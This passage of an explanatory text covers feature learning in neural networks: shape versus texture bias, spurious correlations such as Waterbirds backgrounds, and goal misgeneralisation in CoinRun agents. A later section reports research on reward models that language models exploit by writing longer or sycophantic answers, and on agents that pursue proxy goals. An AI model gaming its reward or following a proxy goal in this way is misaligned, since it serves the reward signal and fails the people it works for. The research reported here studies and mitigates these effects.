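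$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)[y']}},\qquad\qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_{y}e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}$$

Ordinary classifiers use the first formula. The second formula sums the exponentials of all the scores, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to one.

This works because an ordinary classifier's label probabilities depend only on the gaps between its scores, so a JEM can use the scores' overall level to represent how probable an image is. Suppose there are two labels, and one image scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for "elephant", while another scores 7 and 5. The gap is 2 for both images, so both have an 88% probability of "cat". But the sum in the second formula is $e^5$, or about 148, times as large for the second image, so the model assigns that image about 148 times the probability.

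The network learns to label images in the usual way. Learning $p(x)$ is harder because $Z$ is a sum over every possible image, which is impossible to compute in practice. Each training step therefore raises the overall score of real images and lowers that of images the network itself generates. The program generates an image by changing a stored one in 20 small steps, each towards a higher $p(x)$ with a little random noise added. If the network gives a high probability to images that look nothing like photographs, this procedure tends to find them, and training then lowers their scores.

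The objective to maximise is a mixture of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, c\, \mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

$\mathcal{L}_D$ is the average of $\log p(y\mid x)$ over the training images, and $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the average of $\log p(x)$. The factor $c$ rescales the generative part so that both parts change the weights by comparable amounts. At $\alpha = 0$ the network learns only to label images, and at $\alpha = 1$ it learns only to model them. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks with the same design and training images at 11 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

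The cue-conflict test used ImageNet. To save computation, a separate, fixed network called an autoencoder reduced each photograph to fewer numbers, and the networks received this compressed version. A purely discriminative network trained on the original pixels was about as accurate as the one trained on compressed images. All 11 networks had the same compression, so it can't explain a difference between them.

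Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$. The best mixed networks reached nearly 0.7, well above AlexNet and ResNet-50 but below people and Imagen. This is better evidence for an effect of the objective than any comparison between Imagen and a ResNet, although there were only two training runs per setting. Some of the rise might also come from longer training, because the networks with the highest $\alpha$ took longer to converge. Hermann and colleagues had found that tripling the length of training raised shape bias by 7 points in a network with strong augmentation.

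The score at $\alpha = 1$ is unreliable because the factor $1-\alpha$ is then zero, so the labels play no part in training. The network can still learn to model images, but $p(x)$ depends only on the sum of the exponentials, so nothing connects any particular output with cats. Chang Ortega and colleagues note that the classification layer stays random, and they leave this endpoint out of one of their shape-bias plots.

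This also weakens the paper's main finding, that networks resemble people most at intermediate values of $\alpha$ on all six tests. A network that has never seen a label is bound to do badly on any test that requires it to name categories. On the cue-conflict images, shape bias alone keeps rising as $\alpha$ increases. The best match to people falls at around 0.5 or 0.6 only because the comparison also includes accuracy.

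The gloss test is a fairer comparison because the researchers fitted a separate classifier to the purely generative network's features. In an earlier study, a generative network predicted people's gloss ratings better than a discriminative network of a different design. Among JEMs, the purely discriminative network did better than the purely generative one, and an equal mixture of the two objectives did best. The features of intermediate networks were also the best for estimating the lighting and the height of the bumps on the surface. At least for these rendered surfaces, the training objective changed the features the networks learned as well as their answers.

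### Matching human disagreement

Some photographs are ambiguous even without an artificial conflict. CIFAR-10H contains more than 511,000 human judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, about 51 for each image. If 70% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 30% call it a dog, a network that classifies images as people do should give roughly those probabilities.

Chang Ortega and colleagues measured the match with cross-entropy, where lower is better, using people's answers as the target. For this animal, a network that assigns 70% to cat and 30% to dog scores 0.61, and one that assigns 99% to cat and 1% to dog scores 1.39. Both would count as correct if the official label were "cat". The researchers trained JEMs on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, with no information about disagreement, and got the closest match at $\alpha = 0.8$.

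Their explanation is that discriminative networks learn the most common answer but underestimate the uncertainty, while too little training on labels blurs the categories. Alternatively, the mixed networks may just be less confident about everything. Spreading the probabilities more evenly would improve an overconfident network's score even if it couldn't tell which images people find ambiguous. The baselines were standard networks that weren't recalibrated this way, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

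### How modelling images could favour shape

A network can label a photograph using any local patch that predicts the class, and elephant skin predicts "elephant" very well. To model photographs, it has to give a higher probability to images whose parts fit together than to a jumble of equally realistic patches. Shape is a large part of what makes them fit together, which is the proposed reason why a higher $\alpha$ should increase shape's influence.

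The first half of this has good independent support from BagNets, which labelled most ImageNet photographs from tiny patches. The second half is more speculative, but Chang Ortega and colleagues tested one consequence of it. They changed cue-conflict images in small steps towards a higher $p(x)$, as in training, and then had the network label the results. This raised shape bias in networks with $\alpha$ of 0.3 or more and made almost no difference at $\alpha = 0$. In the examples they show, the texture fades while the outline survives. The networks trained to model images seem to assign a higher probability to the shape-consistent version. This doesn't prove that global coherence is the reason, since a general bias towards smoother images could have a similar effect.

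Chang Ortega and colleagues also tried to explain why the best $\alpha$ varies between tests. It was 0.3 for predicting which parts of an image people find informative, and they suggest this is because people attend to the features that best separate categories, which $p(y\mid x)$ captures. It was 0.8 on CIFAR-10H, and they suggest this is because people disagree about statistically unusual images, which $p(x)$ identifies. They call these interpretations post hoc. The second would be easy to check by measuring whether the images people disagree about have a low $p(x)$.

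### Blurring the test images

Imagen shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes much of the fine texture. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, suspected that this explained Imagen's results better than its training objective did. They tested OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, and changed only the test images, using low-pass filtering. This removes fine detail, either by blurring an image or by shrinking it and enlarging it again. The accuracy figures below are averages over 17 sets of altered images.

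| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shrinking the images accounts for most of the gap between OpenCLIP and Imagen, since OpenCLIP was not retrained. An ordinary ResNet-101 also had a shape bias of 0.80 when tested on blurred images, slightly more than Jaini and colleagues had achieved by training a ResNet-50 with noise. Wolff and colleagues point out that human vision loses fine detail too, especially when an image appears for only a fifth of a second.

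This seriously weakens the case based on Imagen. It is a weaker objection for the other two generators, because Stable Diffusion received images at 512 × 512 pixels and Parti at 256 × 256, and both still scored above 90%.

The objection doesn't apply to the JEMs in the same way, since they were all tested on the same images, whatever their $\alpha$. A network with a high $\alpha$ might well learn to ignore fine detail, but the objective would still be the cause, acting through that insensitivity. Testing the JEM with $\alpha = 0$ on blurred images would show how much a generative objective adds beyond the effect of blurring.

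### Uneven cues

Style transfer covers the whole image with texture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, painted the background white and tested a standard ResNet-50 again. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 66%. When they also shrank the object to half its size, the bias rose to 88%, because halving the object's size quarters its textured area but only halves the length of its outline.

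Geirhos and colleagues had tried images without a textured background and still found a texture bias. However, they filled plain silhouettes with texture, and a silhouette lacks the contours inside the object, such as the edge of a cat's leg against its body. In Wolff and Wolff's own experiments with simple coloured, patterned and geometric figures, networks relied on whichever feature covered more pixels, whether it was a colour, a texture or a shape. (How an easy feature can crowd out a harder one during training is a separate question.)

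Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the people in the comparison answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead. They also avoided conflicting cues by removing one kind of cue at a time and measuring how much of its accuracy a classifier kept.

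When Burgert and colleagues smoothed images to reduce texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts such as ears and wheels, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture. But by their own measurements, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture in place, so the network probably relies on texture more than the 80% suggests.

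None of this explains why shape bias rises with $\alpha$, because all the JEMs were tested on the same uneven images. But a different background could greatly raise or lower the same network's shape bias, so the gap between a value of 0.7 and the human figure of 0.96 is hard to interpret.

### What the ratio leaves out

A network that labels 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture has a shape bias of 80%. A network that labels 80% by shape and 20% by texture has the same shape bias, although it recognises far more images. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that the ratio can't show whether a network has become better at using shape or just worse at using texture.

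They found a clear case of the second kind in networks whose weights they had stored with less and less precision. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, as expected, but shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. Sensitivity to both shape and texture fell on a new test that measures each cue separately.

The cue-conflict test's limited choice of labels causes another problem. ImageNet networks have 1,000 classes, but the test accepts only 16 categories. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and rabbits aren't on the list, the test records "cat". With all 1,000 classes available, ImageNet networks labelled an average of 4% of the cue-conflict images by shape and 21% by texture. Restricting them to the 16 categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. People also had trouble with the images and often disagreed about which texture they saw.

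The new test, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as a honeycomb. For each image, the network's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all its classes, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 1/2. The average score for each cue measures the network's sensitivity to it, and the ratio of the two averages measures its preference. A standard ResNet-50 was almost neutral on this test, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original test.

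REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. It presents each cue in a pure form, so it measures how well a network can use shape or texture, not which one decides the label when they disagree. Kim and colleagues also validated it partly by checking that training methods designed to encourage the use of shape raised the shape preference it measured, so their expectations helped decide which test looked more reliable.

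Their criticism matters for the JEMs because raising $\alpha$ reduces the influence of the labels on training, which could make a network worse at recognising textures without making it any better at recognising shapes. The ratio would still rise. The rotation network in Hermann and colleagues' table shows that this can happen when the objective changes.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ratio in another way. It tests networks on generated pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so ignoring texture doesn't help. Training on images with random textures greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score.

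The same test suggests that the objective can matter for recognising overall shape. A vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches from all over the image, recognised both pictures in 24% of pairs after training on labels. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned to match images with text, recognised both in 78%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. However, they learned from different images, a confound that the JEM study was designed to remove. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that adding language guidance to training on labels made networks rely more on shape, but it measured this with cue-conflict images.

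## When two features predict the label equally well

An ordinary photograph of an elephant shows both an elephant's shape and an elephant's skin, so a network can label it correctly from either. The same thing happens whenever two features agree on every training example. Suppose that in the mushroom app's training set every poisonous mushroom has pale gills and no edible one does, and that the engineers also laid a ruler beside each poisonous mushroom before photographing it. Pale gills and rulers then predict poison equally well, and they disagree only when a user photographs a poisonous mushroom in a wood. The ruler is a spurious feature. (An agent that learns from rewards can face the same ambiguity, for instance if the coin it should collect is always in the same place.)

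### Equal losses, different labels

Let $g$ be +1 for pale gills and −1 for dark ones, let $r$ be +1 with a ruler and −1 without, and let the app's score for "poisonous" be $ag + br$. On every training photograph, the score in favour of the correct label is $a+b$, so the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$, which depends only on the sum of the two weights.

| Weight on gills | Weight on ruler | Training loss | Score for a poisonous mushroom without a ruler |
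|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 4 (poisonous) |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0 (undecided) |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | −4 (edible) |

Switching to squared error or adding class weights wouldn't distinguish these three classifiers either, because all three give identical scores on every training photograph. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't help.

The outcome therefore depends on how training reaches a low loss. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. If both weights start at zero and the two signals are equally strong, the weights stay equal. If the ruler's signal is three times as strong (±3 instead of ±1), its weight grows three times as fast and then multiplies a signal three times as large. The ruler then contributes nine tenths of the score, so the app labels the mushroom in the wood "edible".

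Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that maximum-margin classifiers lean towards strong signals in general. Among the linear classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label, the maximum-margin one has the smallest value of

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is how much the classifier relies on that direction once all directions have the same scale. Relying on a direction with high variance adds little to the sum. L2 regularisation has the same effect.

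Their remedy, whitening, rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of one. In their simulation, the spurious feature was five times as strong as the intended one and matched the label in 90% of training examples. Their formula for large datasets predicts that, after whitening, the intended feature will contribute about 46 times as much to the score as the spurious one. But as the spurious feature's match with the label approaches 100%, that ratio falls to 1, because whitening removes the advantage of a stronger signal without adding information about which feature the designers intended.

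### An easy feature against a hard one

In a deep network, some features are also easier to compute than others. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on artificial images, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They then trained decoders, simple classifiers like the probes described earlier, to see which features the layers retained.

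When colour and shape both always gave the right label, decoders could read colour almost perfectly from a trained AlexNet, but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture were the two predictors, decoders could read shape more easily. In both cases, the feature that was easier to read after training was also easier to read from an untrained network. Texture is often the easy cue in ImageNet photographs but was the harder one here, so which feature is easy depends on the images.

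Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network could favor an easy feature over a more reliable one. Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. The first half contained an easy feature, which a single layer could compute. The second half contained a hard one, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two entries, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither entry alone predicts the XOR, so a network has to combine them in a hidden layer. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it (its predictivity) from 50% to 100%.

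With the easy feature at 80%, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one, even though the hard one was more accurate at 90%. When the two features disagree, the hard one is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all cases and the easy one in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, so an ideal learner would follow the hard feature whenever they disagree. However, the training set had only 256 examples, and a network that can memorise the exceptions has less to gain from the better rule.

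Decoders could read the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it. More powerful decoders, trained on 2,048 examples, did little better. Yet a decoder could recover the value of a single input with about 80% accuracy, even when that input came from the half that was useless for predicting the label. The networks had kept some information about the inputs to the XOR without computing it, so the difference is in encoding as well as cue weighting.

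The result was different when the easy feature had a predictivity of 0.65 and the hard one 0.9. Before training, decoders read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard one at chance. The network learned the easy feature first, and both the use and the decodability of that feature rose sharply. Both then fell as the network learned the hard feature, but stayed above chance. At the end of training, the network still used the hard feature less than 80% of the time.

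In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove part of this for a network with one hidden layer. In their version, the XOR always gives the right label, and the easy feature gives the wrong one in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The weights on the easy feature grow exponentially from the start. Soon the network classifies most examples confidently, which leaves little error to help it learn the XOR.

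The easy feature stops growing when the exceptions push back as hard as the other examples push forward. If $\gamma$ is the size of the network's score, this happens when

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

In a simplified model with a single hidden unit, the XOR feature then grows at a rate of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma$. The rate is 0.40 if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 if 1% are, and 0.014 if 0.1% are, so a network trained with few exceptions can take a very long time to learn the XOR. If the exceptions become rare enough as the inputs get longer, accuracy on the exceptions tends to zero, even with enough examples to learn the XOR on its own. In simulations with more exceptions, the network did learn the XOR, but other hidden units still represented the easy feature.

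### Waterbirds: the average or the worst group

An engineer who knows about a spurious feature can change the objective. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* with Waterbirds, a benchmark they created by combining photographs of birds with photographs of backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier that used only the background would be right about 95% of the time on those images. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images.

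Let $L_g$ be the average loss on group $g$, which has $n_g$ of the $n$ images. Ordinary training minimises the average over all images, and the alternative minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

$$L_{\text{average}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g, \qquad\qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_g L_g$$

Waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the weight in the average loss, but they can determine the entire worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each loss, varying the amount of regularisation.

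| Regularisation | Loss | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images | Average, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Standard | Worst-group | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Average | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Worst-group | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Early stopping | Average | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| Early stopping | Worst-group | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

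With standard regularisation, the networks fitted every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. When the loss is close to zero on every image, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both close to zero, so a network that minimises one also minimises the other. Class weights lost their effect in the cat-and-dog networks for the same reason. On celebrity faces, both losses gave 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, but on Waterbirds the worst-group loss raised that accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%. Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that the worst-group loss achieves nothing in this situation therefore fits only the first result. Although the two losses have the same minimum, different networks can attain it, and training with each loss can reach a different one.

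A strong L2 penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, so the choice of loss matters again. Under the average loss, the network with the strong penalty classified 97.6% of all training images correctly, but only 35.7% of those in its worst group. Accuracy on the rare birds fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. The early-stopping result fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a network learns the easy feature first, since training ended before this network had learned the exceptions. Under the worst-group loss, the same regularisation raised accuracy on the worst group to about 85% and lowered average accuracy only slightly.

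The drawback is that someone has to label the background of every training image. The engineers also have to know that backgrounds are the problem.

### Refitting only the last layer

Networks that rely on the background can still encode the bird well but give it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained in the ordinary way on images like those in Waterbirds scored 73.8% on its worst group with the original backgrounds and 93.7% without them. A network that had seen no exceptions to the link between bird and background in training went from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained on birds without backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the other two had lost very little information about birds.

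This suggested that the network could be repaired with little retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only its last layer, fitting a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. They did the same for three other tasks. In classifying hair colour, the spurious feature is gender. In judging whether two sentences contradict each other, it is the presence of words such as "never". In detecting toxic comments, it is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women. The table gives accuracy on the group that each network classified least accurately.

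| Task | Ordinary training | New last layer | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Contradictions | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The new layer did about as well as a whole network trained with the worst-group loss, and it needed group labels only for the small set. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background does help predict the label when 95% of the images follow the pattern. Since the encoding did not change, the improvement must come from the weights on the cues.

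Decoders couldn't recover the XOR feature, but the Waterbirds network had an advantage because it had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on "Dominoes", images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The bottom half always gave the right label. When the digit did too, the networks relied entirely on the digit and got every mismatched image wrong. Decoders could still identify coats and dresses well. They failed only with cars and trucks, and even these were easy to decode once the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images.

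The two studies are therefore compatible. Hermann and Lampinen's hard feature predicted the wrong label 10% of the time, so learning it was less useful than learning to recognise a coat. It was also an XOR, so neither input alone helped predict the label, whereas a sleeve or a collar alone is some evidence of a coat. A network seems to retain a useful feature it doesn't rely on if the feature is not too hard to learn and at least a few training examples require it.

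Shape and texture are an intermediate case. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet network using the repainted photographs described earlier, which raised its shape bias from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on those photographs gives 81%, so reweighting the final features accounts for only about a fifth of the difference.

### Where a new last layer falls short

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, report that on medical data the method can improve accuracy on the worst group but still leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious features.

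Some researchers found gains even when the new layer's data seemed to have the same imbalance as the original training set. This would be surprising, since such data reward reliance on the bird no more than the original data did. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that the layer benefited from images the network hadn't already fitted, but their experiments didn't support this. The apparent exceptions came from methods that balance the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to images the original network gets wrong. When the mix of groups really was the same, a new last layer did no better than ordinary training, which indicates that the repair depends on examples in which the two features disagree.

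Balanced data may still not be enough if the last layer receives the two features already mixed. In many image networks, each learned filter produces a map of its responses across the image, and a pooling step averages each map into a single number. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) examined these maps in networks trained on Dominoes images and found that the same filter often responded to the digit in one place and to the object in another. After averaging, the last layer could give that filter's number more or less weight, but it couldn't separate the digit's contribution from the object's.

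Chew and Wang swapped either the object or the digit for one from another image and measured how much the output changed. The object's share of the total effect was 69.9% after ordinary training, 81.6% with a new last layer, and 95.2% when they also retrained the pooling step so that it could weight some locations more than others. A network trained without the spurious correlation scored 95.6%. Nearly all the necessary information was therefore present just before the pooling step. Whether a fault counts as an encoding problem or a cue-weighting problem can depend on which layer one examines.

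### Models trained on the web

Large vision-language models learn from images and captions on the web rather than from a benchmark in which 95% of the backgrounds match, but objects and settings go together there too. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, without further training. The task in one benchmark, UrbanCars, is to classify a car as an urban or a country type. The images vary in both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow.

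Larger models tended to be more accurate on ImageNet (rank correlation 0.68), but size was barely correlated with accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars (0.05). When only size differed, the larger model was on average 4.2 points worse on that group, though it did better about as often as it did worse. The amount of training data was a better predictor of worst-group accuracy (0.41). Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Different models used the two collections, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

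Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious features that nobody had planted. They started with questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept 124 in which a misleading cue seemed responsible, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. All 15 models they tested, which are now old, scored below chance on these questions, partly because the questions were chosen from those a strong model had got wrong. On newly generated images with the same misleading cues, the models scored between 23% and 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions.

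Training can reduce this reliance even for cues the model wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on images with some of the misleading cues and tested it on images with other cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. Cues like umbrellas are usually informative, so a model that learns to rely less on them does worse on ordinary images.

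### Reward models with the same ambiguity

Reward models often learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. If the preferred response is usually both more accurate and longer, accuracy and length predict the choice almost equally well. A language model trained with that reward model can then get a higher reward by writing longer responses, even if they are no more accurate.

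Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found biases of this kind in five reward models. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, penalised length so much that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and the order of answers by removing a single direction from the final features, just before the layer that computes the reward. This didn't work well for sycophancy (a preference for agreeing with the user) or for favouring the style of particular language models. These two biases seem to be more entangled with other features.

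*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weights in a reward model's last layer, much as Kirichenko and colleagues did with bird classifiers. For each new set of responses, it estimates which attributes influence the reward most and reduces the layer's dependence on them. On a test in which style conflicts with people's preferences, the edit raised one reward model's agreement with people from 20.3% to 56.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The average gain over five models was 18.0 points on this test and 8.3 and 6.9 points on two others.

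Reducing the weight on one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each word fragment it wrote. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

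Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature. A test for this has to include responses from a language model trained on the corrected reward and measure several possible biases at once. Liu and colleagues trained language models on one of their edited reward models and found less padding and less sycophancy, while response quality stayed about the same.

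## An agent rewarded for a coin that was always in the same place

Two equally predictive features can mislead a video game agent that makes hundreds of choices in a row, just as they can mislead a bird classifier that gives each photograph one label. If the agent has only ever found a coin at the far right of a level, its rewards fit "get the coin" and "go right" equally well. When someone moves the coin to the middle, the agent's behaviour depends on whether its network treats the coin as the source of reward or as background.

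### Reward, policy and value

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a policy, the function that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action. The usual objective is the average return, where the return is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a reward of 10 that is 100 steps away counts as about 9.

If the only reward comes at the end, it is hard to tell which of several hundred actions helped. Many methods therefore train a second function, the critic, to estimate the value of each situation, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on. The policy is then known as the actor. After each step, training calculates

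$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the critic's estimates before and after it. If a jump over a pit raises the estimate from 6 to 7, $\delta$ is about 1, and training makes that jump more likely in similar situations. A negative $\delta$ makes the action less likely. After training, the actor chooses the actions and the critic has no influence on them.

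### Running past the coin

The game is CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates the levels. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward is for reaching a coin at the far right, beyond obstacles and enemies.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with the coin always beside the end wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded.

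Counting collected coins understates the problem, because an agent that isn't seeking the coin will often run into it on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained agent, which got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that only moved right, with or without a jump, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent was also better at staying alive, which could explain the difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward. In a similar check by Langosco and colleagues, agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small influence.

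When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went past it much less often, and increasing that share reduced the error further. If the training set still had 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels, which are harder to memorise than the 56 waterbirds on land. Training doesn't need to include every coin position. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it learned to collect coins anywhere.

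### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues also built mazes in which the agent, a mouse, earns its reward by reaching cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner helped, but the agent still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

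In another maze, the reward was at a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent couldn't rely on location to find it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this is an error depends on what the designers intended, because seeking yellow objects and seeking lines earned the same reward in training.

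Training can also fail to distinguish a means from an end. In a third task, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still detoured to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

### Two proxies in one agent

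Langosco and colleagues then examined the CoinRun actor and critic separately. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to assign a high value to the end wall.

If the actor had learned the same thing as the critic, it should have stopped at the wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

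The actor and critic probably differ because they learn different tasks. The critic estimates how close the reward is, and the end wall is a good cue for that. The actor only chooses an action, and in training the correct choice was nearly always to move right. No training episode continued beyond the wall, so training never corrected either of them. They share their convolutional layers and separate only after those, so the same encoding can support two different proxies.

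The agent therefore has no single proxy for the goal. The actor's proxy predicts what the agent will do in a new level. The critic's proxy matters if training continues, because the critic's estimates then determine which actions become more likely. An engineer who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Adding exceptions changes the training data. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, changed the objective. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy actually gets:

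$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in it. Ordinary training maximises the average return over the training levels. Minimax regret instead minimises the largest regret across levels.

Suppose there are only two levels. The cheese is in the corner in one, which makes up 999 of every 1,000 training episodes, and elsewhere in the other. The best possible return is 1 in both levels. The other numbers are invented.

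| Policy | Return, common level | Return, rare level | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Go to the cheese, a little clumsily | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.02 |

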